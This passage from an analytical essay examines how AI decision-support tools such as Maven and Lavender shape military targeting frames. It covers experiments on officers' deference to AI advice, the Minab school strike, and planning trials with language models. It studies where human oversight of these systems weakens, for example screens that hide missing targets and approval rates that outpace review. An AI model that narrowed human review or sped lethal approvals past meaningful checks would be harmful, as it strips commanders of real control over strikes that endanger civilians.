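Junior rank explains some of the failures. Siman-Tov and V. each had to go through an officer who rejected or stopped their warnings. But the devil's advocate unit had access to senior leaders in 2023, and the dissents on Iraq were included in the estimate. Those dissenters were heard but had no authority to move a battalion or cancel a speech.

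In every case in the table except Petrov's, people who held the old frame also had an explanation ready before anyone questioned it, so another report of troops, drills or empty warehouses added little. In Klein's data-frame theory, this would count as preserving a frame by explaining away data that don't fit. A doubter probably needed either evidence that the old explanation could not account for, such as the intelligence that finally convinced Zeira, or an easy precaution that commanders could take while they still disagreed.

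### How much of this is hindsight?

These cases are famous because they went wrong, which makes organisations look more closed-minded than they may be. Suppose officers raise 100 objections to current assessments and ten are right. If a headquarters can't tell good objections from bad and rejects 90% of them all, it will on average turn down nine of the right ones and 81 of the wrong ones. Inquiries later study the nine but not the 81, so each time they find a clear warning that somebody ignored.

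Zeira's defence was roughly that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without going to war. In testimony quoted in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, he said that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it "as data of a drill". He had judged war unlikely that May and been right. His reasoning supports giving war a low probability, but not doing nothing. Under the losses assumed earlier, mobilising all four times would have used up four units and avoided a loss of 20, although repeated mobilisations might also have exhausted the reserves or provoked Egypt.

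The political scientist Robert Jervis also argued in 2006 that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but that the evidence at the time still favoured that conclusion. If he was right, an open-minded agency would still have been wrong, though its doubts might have given policymakers a reason to wait for more inspections.

Some people who challenge a frame are wrong themselves. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, dispute its estimates of Soviet forces. The panel fairly criticised the agency for assuming too readily that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But the panel also treated the lack of evidence for an advanced Soviet submarine-detection system as a possible sign that one existed, and it expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number the Soviet Union built.

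Organisations sometimes accept a correct dissent. In August 1962 John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that the Soviet Union was sending air-defence missiles to Cuba to protect nuclear ones. His analysts judged in September that a nuclear deployment was unlikely. McCone pressed for reconnaissance flights, and on 14 October a U-2 photographed the missile sites. Within two days, President Kennedy's advisers accepted that the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear missiles. McCone had the rank to keep pressing, and a photograph could settle the question, unlike the question of what Sadat or Sinwar intended.

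Israel's devil's advocate unit could provide a fairer test than any of these stories because, for almost fifty years, it wrote down its challenges before anyone knew the outcomes. Counting how many proved right, and how many changed a decision, would show whether the warnings of September 2023 stood out from the unit's usual output. No such count appears to be public.

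## How do AI decision-support tools shape the frame?

Software shaped military frames long before AI. The Anbar task force's spreadsheet had no field for a target's name, and the large screens on the *Vincennes* left out altitude. AI decision-support tools fix more of the frame in advance because they also select which items a person looks at and in what order.

### Forty barges

In a hypothetical case, an air staff trying to starve an enemy army uses an AI tool to find targets. Most of the army's supplies now travel by water, and 40 supply barges go down the canal today.

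| Stage | What is fixed before a reviewer looks | Supply barges left |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Cut the enemy army's supplies | 40 |
| Data sources | Most drones fly over roads | 20 |
| Categories | "Supply barge" or "civilian river traffic" | 12 |
| Detection threshold | Drop anything that scores below 0.8 | 6 |
| Ranking | Show the 50 highest-ranked targets | 2 |
| Screen | Approve or reject each one | 2 |

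The objective limits the search to supplies and whatever carries them. The staff chose the drone routes when it still believed everything moved by road.

Developers chose the categories when they trained the tool, perhaps two years ago. They had thousands of pictures of army trucks but very few of barges carrying army supplies, so the tool misclassifies eight of the 20 visible barges as civilian traffic and gives many of the others low scores. Someone set the threshold at 0.8 to limit false alarms, which excludes six more barges. Someone else weighted each type of target by military value, and the tool uses those weights to rank the remaining six barges among several hundred trucks, bridges and depots.

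Even if the reviewer then judges all 50 items on the screen correctly, the canal will look like a minor route because only two of them are barges. The reviewer can reject a fishing boat that the tool has listed as a supply barge, but cannot approve the 38 barges that are missing from the screen. Approving or rejecting items also gives the reviewer no way to say that the force is attacking the wrong thing.

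Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might bring back six barges along with 200 fishing boats, and someone would have to check them all. A busy headquarters could reasonably leave it at 0.8.

Real tools can offer more than two options. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, 2026), describes a plausible case. Analysts ask a system to find targets, and it combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of harm to civilians. One analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already nearby. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius, and the officer, commander and military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that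 the target escapes.

The people in this example make a difficult choice with information they might otherwise have lacked. But every option pairs a weapon with something to carry it. The people could also follow the vehicles to their destination or leave them alone, but nobody asks for those options. In decision-theory notation, the tool has helped to supply A, the set of actions, as well as the probabilities.

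### How past approvals harden the categories

Developers can retrain a tool on its users' approvals and rejections of earlier results, which provide labels without extra labelling work. However, an approval records only that a reviewer agreed with the tool. If a reviewer approved a strike on a barge, for example, the barge may have carried flour for a village, and sinking it may have had no effect on the opposing army. Developers also get no labels for items the tool never showed anyone.

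Suppose equal numbers of army trucks and supply barges are moving, and the tool divides tomorrow's drone hours between roads and canal in proportion to today's approvals. It starts with 90% of the hours over roads, so it finds nine trucks for every barge. Reviewers who make no mistakes will still approve nine trucks for every barge, so the split stays at 90% and 10%, and anyone who checks the records will find that they support that split.

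Now suppose reviewers approve 80% of the trucks but only 40% of the barges, because barges look civilian. The ratio of road hours to canal hours doubles with each round, from 9 to 18, then 36, then 72. After three rounds the canal gets 1.4% of the drone hours, even though it carries half the traffic and nobody decided to ignore it. Sending a few drones to random places would expose the error, but would leave fewer hours for known routes.

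Two of the faults that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list could have similar effects. A tool may learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, and one that developers reward for following existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. They also warn that users who hand more of their reasoning to the system may lose the skill to do it themselves, and then rely on it even more. These warnings draw partly on laboratory work on AI models, and it is unclear whether Maven, the main American system, learns from approvals as the barge example assumes.

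### Maven in late 2026

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, has two main parts. One is computer vision, which uses algorithms trained on large numbers of images and drone videos to identify objects in new footage. The other is a single display that combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) adds that, as of March, Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside Maven and helped planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. Computer vision therefore sorts objects into categories, and the language model helps planners rank targets.

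Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. A wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The software has also spread beyond targeting into logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

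*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This could make a bad frame easier or harder to notice. When one database lists a building as a barracks and another lists it as a clinic, the conflict is a simple sign that somebody should look again. A merged system may settle the conflict before anyone sees it. But analysts who don't have time to open both databases would miss the conflict anyway. The effect depends largely on whether the merged system displays conflicting entries or picks one.

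Shared software also spreads mistakes further than a spreadsheet kept by one headquarters, because a wrong label in a common system can mislead every staff that uses it.

### Lavender and the definition of a militant

Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza, applies categories to people. Georgia Tech classes it as decision support. The fullest public account is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

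According to Abraham, the number of people marked depended on where officers set the threshold and how broadly they defined an operative. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers. A photograph is usually enough to identify a tank, but whether a policeman on the Hamas government's payroll is an operative depends on the definition used.

The article's most quoted claim is that officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target, mainly to check that the person was male. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), who study military technology, state that this reporting was probably wrong, so the figure is poor evidence of how Israeli officers worked. More time would not solve the problem with definitions, because a reviewer with an hour for each name would still be comparing people with a definition that someone else had written.

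### Fourteen minutes a target

Speed limits what a reviewer can question. The US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to a Washington Post report that Georgia Tech cites. Suppose 20 reviewers each worked one 12-hour shift that day. Their combined 240 hours would allow about 14 minutes of one person's time per target. If two people had to check every target, each would have about seven minutes.

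The pace later fell. Harper reports Stanley's statement that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 342 a day, which would give the same 20 reviewers 42 minutes for each target. The headquarters would have needed about 333 reviewers to spend four hours on each of the first day's 1,000 targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed them all in five and a half hours.

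In 14 minutes a reviewer could probably compare a recent image with the target's description and check whether the target is on a list of protected sites. That isn't enough time to discover that the enemy has moved its supplies to the canal. A reviewer who suspected this would fall behind by stopping to write it down.

This arithmetic may overstate how rushed the work was. Staffs choose many fixed targets, such as bases and air-defence sites, long before a war, and may spend days on each. For those targets, the danger is that the earlier work is out of date, and the final minutes are the last chance to notice.

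### What happened at Minab?

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to a UN investigation described in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had put the death toll at 175 or more.

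The school stood beside a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to news reports summarised by Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* also reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used coordinates based on the old data.

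In September a UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the naval facility had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that US forces aimed at the school building and were reckless in failing to verify what it was. The missiles apparently hit their intended coordinates, and the error was in how the building had been classified.

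Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the software prompted people to question an old label and they went ahead without doing so. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. He called the Minab strike a failure of basic targeting standards, under which the first image of a possible target is only a starting point.

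It is still unclear whether AI played any part. When reporters asked in March, the defence secretary's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Maven was in use during the campaign, but this does not show that it suggested the school, ranked it or displayed it to anyone. An out-of-date label would also mislead a person working from a printed list. AI could have contributed indirectly by raising the number of targets until nobody had time to re-check old ones. This would fit the claim about expediency, but it is a guess, and little evidence about the inquiry is public. The Pentagon had released no findings by July, according to the Associated Press (2026), and in October it was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold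 Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

### Can the same tools widen a frame?

Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI this way makes some sense, because people put off the dull work of comparing thousands of old database entries with recent images. Software could flag a playground beside a building listed as a barracks.

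Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, list other uses that officials or companies have proposed, some of which were already available. They include spotting odd ship movements, mapping supply chains, gauging public opinion and arguing against an analyst's findings. REASON, a US research programme, is meant to challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions so that the analysts improve their arguments.

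Anomaly detection is useful because it can work without the right category. Suppose the canal normally carries 20 barges of all kinds a day, with a standard deviation of four, and one day it carries 45, more than six standard deviations above normal. Software that only counts barges can flag this even if nobody has thought of supply barges. That gives the staff a reason to question their list of explanations, which Bayes' rule did not give the analyst watching the border.

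An enemy who moves gradually can avoid triggering the alarm. If traffic grows by one barge a day and the software compares each day with the previous 30, today's count is always 15.5 above the average. But the growth also widens the normal range, so the count is only about 1.8 standard deviations high (ignoring random variation). An alarm set at three standard deviations would never go off, although after two months the canal would carry 60 more barges a day. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and if the software monitors 500 separate counts, the three-deviation setting will already produce one or two a day by chance.

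Software can also raise alarms because it is being used in an unfamiliar setting. Probasco and colleagues warn that models tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston may do badly in Germany. Operators can't always tell whether a burst of strange detections means that the enemy has changed tactics or only that the roofs look different from those in the training images.

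In 2019, US special forces in Syria were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, and had most of their surveillance pointed at it. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but people interpreted it within the frame they already had, in which a vehicle near the raid was a threat.

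### Does cheap prediction leave more room for judgment?

US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support tools. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a belief that such tools preserve human judgment because a person still authorises the strike. They argue that the tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and expect the scope of human oversight to shrink further as the systems improve. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in September also told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

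In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that relying on AI makes people more important in war. They draw on the economic principle that when a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Lindsay, who observed the task force in Anbar, gives the example in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* of a baker whose cheaper bread raises the demand for butter and jam. Similarly, machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgment it needs more valuable. In the formula for expected value, AI makes P(s) easier to estimate, but somebody still has to decide which actions and states to include and how to score the results.

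According to the summary in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, machines may replace people where the problem is well defined and data are plentiful, but such cases are rare in war. People will therefore have to choose which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take, and even junior staff will need some understanding of the politics. The need for human judgement is more pressing against an intelligent enemy, who will try to change the problem. If a tool becomes good at finding trucks, for instance, the enemy might buy barges.

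Much of this is compatible with the memo. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe what an organisation needs, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe what the person at the end of the process can do. As AI makes prediction easier, the need for judgment grows, but people still have to supply it. A headquarters could need more judgment and still give each reviewer only 14 minutes and two buttons.

They disagree more seriously over whether the work divides into prediction for machines and judgment for people. In the memo's example, the system also drafts the options and ranks the targets by priority. Any such ranking reflects somebody's values, so the tool is applying judgments that its developers or an earlier staff made. Goldfarb and Lindsay could fairly answer that these are human judgments too, and that their argument explains why they matter so much. But the people who made them may be thousands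 of miles away and may never learn about the barges, and the commander responsible for the strike may not know that anyone chose the weights behind the ranking.

The other disagreement is about what headquarters will do as the tools improve, and evidence could help resolve this one. Suppose a tool cuts the work of preparing a target from two hours to 12 minutes. A staff with 240 working hours a day could raise its daily output from 120 targets to 1,200, or keep to 120 and have 216 hours left to ask whether it is attacking the right things. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies that the staff has good reason to spend the time on that question, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect something closer to the increase in output.

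The opening day against Iran looks like the first choice, but it is a special case because surprise is very valuable and fades quickly. Stanley's comments on the campaign, quoted by Harper, support each side a little. He presented 13,000 targets in 38 days as an achievement, a figure that counts strikes but not what they accomplished. He then said that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last, and asked whether its supply chains could support months or years of fighting at that rate. The speed of the targeting led him to that question, which is about the frame.

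Lindsay's later article gives a reason to doubt the more hopeful view. He expects militaries that adopt AI to also adopt more standardised procedures, because automated systems work best in orderly settings. A headquarters might then respond to its greater need for judgment by writing more rules, which would fix even more of the decision before a reviewer sees it.

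## Do officers defer to AI recommendations?

Critics of AI decision-support tools fear that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

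Experiments published in 2026 give little support to critics who say officers defer to AI. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong AI advice, and Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI. But an officer who rejects a recommendation may still accept the task it was meant to serve.

### Friend or enemy?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public participants had also attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the public in 2022.

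Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice pictures with feedback, then ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, they received advice from what was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

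The main comparison covers AI advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves. Each picture with advice counts as one trial.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

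The first and last percentages differ because they have different denominators. The 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures and got AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 519 trials. So the 516 trials seem to include all the easy ones with AI advice, and nobody could make this mistake in about half of those because the advice was right. The last row comes from a regression that uses only the trials with wrong advice (870 for both groups together) and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its estimates are about twice as high, as expected, and the cadets do better on either measure.

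The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down 89% of good corrections, which seems unlikely. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the first answer, but random advice would do so only about half the time, leaving about 260 cadet trials instead of 516. The "rejections" therefore probably include many cases in which cadets were right the first time, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer.

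A rough calculation suggests that the almost identical 44% and 45% may hide a large difference between the groups. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well later, correct advice would have matched their answers about 199 times and contradicted them about 59 times, and they would have kept a wrong answer in about 30 of those 59 trials, or half. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right, and by the same calculation they would have kept a wrong answer in about 80% of such trials. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

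Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Neither factor had much effect on the public group. The cadets' response to testing is good evidence that they were weighing the advice and not just ignoring it.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but accept that they can't prove it. In their regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts somewhat against that explanation. The cadets were also volunteers, and made up fewer than half of those the researchers contacted. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said that their training is "probably not representative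 of the average military right now".

The advice in this experiment was wrong about half the time, and a headquarters would soon stop using a tool that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a tool get 200 targets right may check the next target less carefully than a cadet who has never used the tool.

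The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In these errors, people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In the air staff's search for supply barges, the 38 barges missing from the reviewer's screen would lead to this kind of error.

### A replica of a targeting tool

The Israeli experiments more closely resembled work in a real headquarters. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, University of Haifa legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reconstructed the interface of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making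 in Targeting Processes* describes a plan for personnel to assess intelligence about a target, supplied either by AI or by human analysts.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Their second experiment added explanations, which a reader commenting on the Schneier on Security post describes as three pieces of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky writes that the explanations eliminated the gap between AI and human sources, but the abstract says only that they reduced the aversion to AI.

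The same reader lists personal traits associated with approving more strikes, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics. If that summary is right, two officers could see the same screen and decide differently for reasons unrelated to the software.

Comparing AI with human sources shows which people trust more, but they may trust both too much. Suppose only half of the proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 80% of those from human analysts and 70% of those from AI. They are warier of the AI but still approve far too many of its recommendations. Their preference for human analysts is an error only if the AI is at least as reliable.

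Shereshevsky calls this "a single study with clear limitations". The study fits poorly with press accounts of Lavender, such as Fortune (2024), in which unnamed officers said they spent only seconds checking each target. Both could be true, because participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching and have no queue of thousands of names to get through. They also know that nobody will die, though it's hard to say whether that would make them defer more or less.

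Other experiments have produced different results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats and then got random feedback from a robot. They reversed enough of their choices to reduce their accuracy by about 20% in each of two experiments. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short videos of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had labels in the style of an object-recognition tool, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect, though an experiment with only 81 people could have missed a modest one.

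Confidence probably explains part of the difference. Dobos and colleagues think their trainees trusted what they could see for themselves. In the robot experiments, people whose first answer was wrong were less confident and more likely to reverse it. If people rely on a machine mainly when they are unsure, results from clear pictures of aircraft will understate how much analysts defer when they judge an enemy's intentions from a few intercepted messages.

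### What makes senior officers trust a system

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. The services pick generals and admirals from this group, so unlike cadets and trainees, these officers may go on to choose which systems an army buys. He ran the survey in October 2023 as a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imaginary product to measure how much each one matters.

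Officers read about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology to fight an equally strong enemy. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which differed in nine ways, such as purpose, precision and the number of civilians it would kill. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most, with the highest level lowering it by 0.31 compared with a version that killed at most two civilians. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 over no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with partial human control. Officers also trusted AI slightly more for collecting intelligence than for strikes (a difference of 0.07). Trust did not clearly differ by whether the system worked on land, in the air or in space, or by whether China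 and Russia already had it.

These officers don't seem to be overly impressed by AI, but the survey asked them about imaginary systems, and they answered without the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a war. Because the officers were rating a battlefield technology, that inference depends on his argument that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another.

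### Rejecting an answer and questioning the task

In both the West Point and the Israeli experiments, participants decided whether to accept an answer to a question that somebody else had posed. The West Point experiment allowed only two answers, that an aircraft was friendly or that it was enemy. If one of the pictures had shown an airliner, like the aircraft in the *Vincennes* incident, both answers would have been wrong and the form would have had no space for the right one.

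Whether to accept a recommendation and whether to question the task are separate decisions, so an officer in the bridge campaign could combine them in four ways.

| | Keeps the task | Questions the task |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | Approves a strike on a bridge | Approves the strike, but reports that supplies now come by barge |
| Rejects the recommendation | Stops the strike because the picture is out of date | Stops the strike and asks whether an army short of supplies would give up |

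The two experiments can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. An officer who rejected all 50 targets would show no automation bias, but might then ask the tool for 50 better bridges without questioning whether bridges should be the targets.

Rejecting a machine's output can even keep a bad frame in place. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct data because they were already so sure of an attack.

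Sceptical reviewers also have little control over how much a headquarters attacks. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten of the AI's targets, they would still approve about 1,800 a year, at least 18 times as many as before. He and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that the laws of war permit but don't require attacks on lawful targets, and that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't attack everything. Their argument is theoretical, with no data on whether this happens. If they are right, thousands of careful approvals could greatly expand a war without anyone deciding to expand it.

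The experiments provide some evidence about questioning a frame. Someone who approves everything without looking will never notice that the recommendations have stopped making sense, and most of these participants evidently did look. The cadets also considered how well tested their adviser was, so they were assessing the source of the advice as well as the aircraft in front of them.

What a person does after rejecting an answer also matters. A reviewer who has rejected ten fishing boats in a row can go on to the eleventh item or ask why the tool keeps confusing fishing boats with supply barges. In the Kosovo bus case, people made progress by asking why the students had stopped riding. The West Point and Israeli experiments didn't record what participants did after each decision, so they can't show how often rejecting an answer leads people to ask why the tool gave it.

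Explanations like those in the second Israeli experiment might help officers judge the tool's answer more than they help them question the frame. Three pieces of source data can help an officer judge whether a barge belongs on the list, but they don't show whether the tool missed other barges. A note that most of the drones had flown over roads would be more useful for judging what the tool might have missed, although it would help little with the decision about the barge on the screen.

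Lushenko's survey comes closest to addressing the goals in a frame, because he varied the AI's purpose and the number of civilians it would kill, and officers' trust changed in response. But he chose the purposes, and the officers could only rate them. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, described the human role similarly during the war with Iran, giving an assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). An officer could make all of those decisions conscientiously without asking what the shooting was meant to achieve.

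A small change to the West Point experiment would make it a test of framing. Researchers could mix a few airliners in with the military aircraft, keep "friendly" and "enemy" as the only two answers, and add a comment box. Half of the participants would get AI advice that confidently called each airliner friendly or enemy, and the rest would get no advice. If fewer people in the group with AI advice wrote that an airliner was neither, the AI would have made the frame harder to question, even if those participants had rejected most of its advice.

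## What happened when planning staffs used language models?

Staffs that planned with language models usually finished their briefs and orders much faster, but nobody running these trials measured whether they questioned their frames more or less often. A few incidents suggest that either can happen. In one war game, a team stuck with a bad plan because of a flawed AI recommendation, and in another, a surprising AI result led officers to notice an assumption they hadn't known they were making.

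Most of the trials took place in US military classrooms from 2024 onwards. They had few participants and rarely a control group, and the people who ran them usually wrote the reports. They still add to the experiments on cadets and targeting, because a planning staff writes its own problem statement and can therefore get the problem wrong.

### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, compared two teams on mission analysis. One team of 14 students worked in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. The other team, of two students, used an Army data platform called Vantage to build AI agents, which are language models with set roles and reference documents. One agent identified the tasks, constraints and assumptions in the orders, another analysed the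 enemy and the terrain, and a third combined the results into a problem statement and a mission statement.

The 14 students took about five hours, while the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. That is about 70 person-hours compared with four.

The instructor and student at the college who wrote the article judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the human ones. They also rated the whole AI brief at 60% "equivalence" to the human brief, where 100% meant an exact match. The rating rose to 90% when they excluded the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw.

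That scale cannot measure whether a brief framed the problem better. If the AI brief had correctly restated a problem that the 14 students misread, its score would have gone down. The paper mentions no independent judges. A single comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from the skill of the two students who set it up. The paper claims that the agents exposed hidden assumptions but gives no example.

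### Is a clear problem statement a correct one?

Suppose the air staff writes, "The enemy army receives 500 tonnes of supplies a day by road. We must cut this below the 300 tonnes it needs." The statement is short and measurable, but it leaves out the canal. A colleague writes a rambling draft about roads, some barges nobody has counted, and whether hungry troops would really withdraw. An instructor would probably give the first draft the better mark, although the second raises both doubts that matter.

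The college's paper acknowledges a related worry, that a coherent AI text can hide conflicts a human staff would bring out by arguing. It responds that people will check the output. But checkers can compare the text with the orders much more easily than they can notice what is missing from it.

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested directly for missing content. Most of them work for Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 specific points a good mission analysis should make or mistakes it should avoid. Twenty recent models wrote briefs, and another model marked them. The marking model agreed only moderately with four trained planners, about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

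The best model got 62% of the items right. On average, the briefs made 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the writer had to infer. In about 60% of the failures, the brief simply left the point out. In one scenario, US forces had to protect civilians in Cuba from their government. A brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, so a commander would have had both points but no argument that the plan would work.

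Some errors could also make a wrong frame harder to reconsider. Where the experts had listed a specific mistake to avoid in the section on known facts, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as confirmed, that mistake appeared in the briefs 44% of the time. A staff expects to recheck its assumptions but treats facts as settled, so it would have little reason to revisit a judgement about the border such as "probably a bluff" once a brief had listed it as a fact.

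These scores have no human baseline, so the 14 students might have done better or worse. A 3,000-word limit also explains some of the omissions, since the two models tested without it in the main experiments scored higher. The experts' list is also a frame, so a brief would get no credit for a sound objection that none of the experts had thought of.

### What did officers do with the time they saved?

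Even an incomplete draft could help a staff reframe a problem if it gave officers more time to think. Three officers from the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division argue in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that it did. During a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, which they say is much faster than most brigades there.

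AI tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order and drafted the documents. The lead planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while colleagues added details, and thirty minutes later the staff had a draft order made from the transcript. Officers framed the problem themselves, and the lead planner worked out the courses of action by hand at a map with the commander and the operations officer.

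The brigade's executive officer also used a tool to write awkward questions for a staff meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This is close to the Critique step in Bryant's loop, because the aim is to find events that would upset the plan. However, the published examples take the plan's purpose as given.

The three officers call the benefit "cognitive time", meaning time to understand the problem, picture the fight and decide which risks to accept. They may well have used the time that way, but they don't record how the staff spent its hours or compare the results with those of a brigade that planned without AI.

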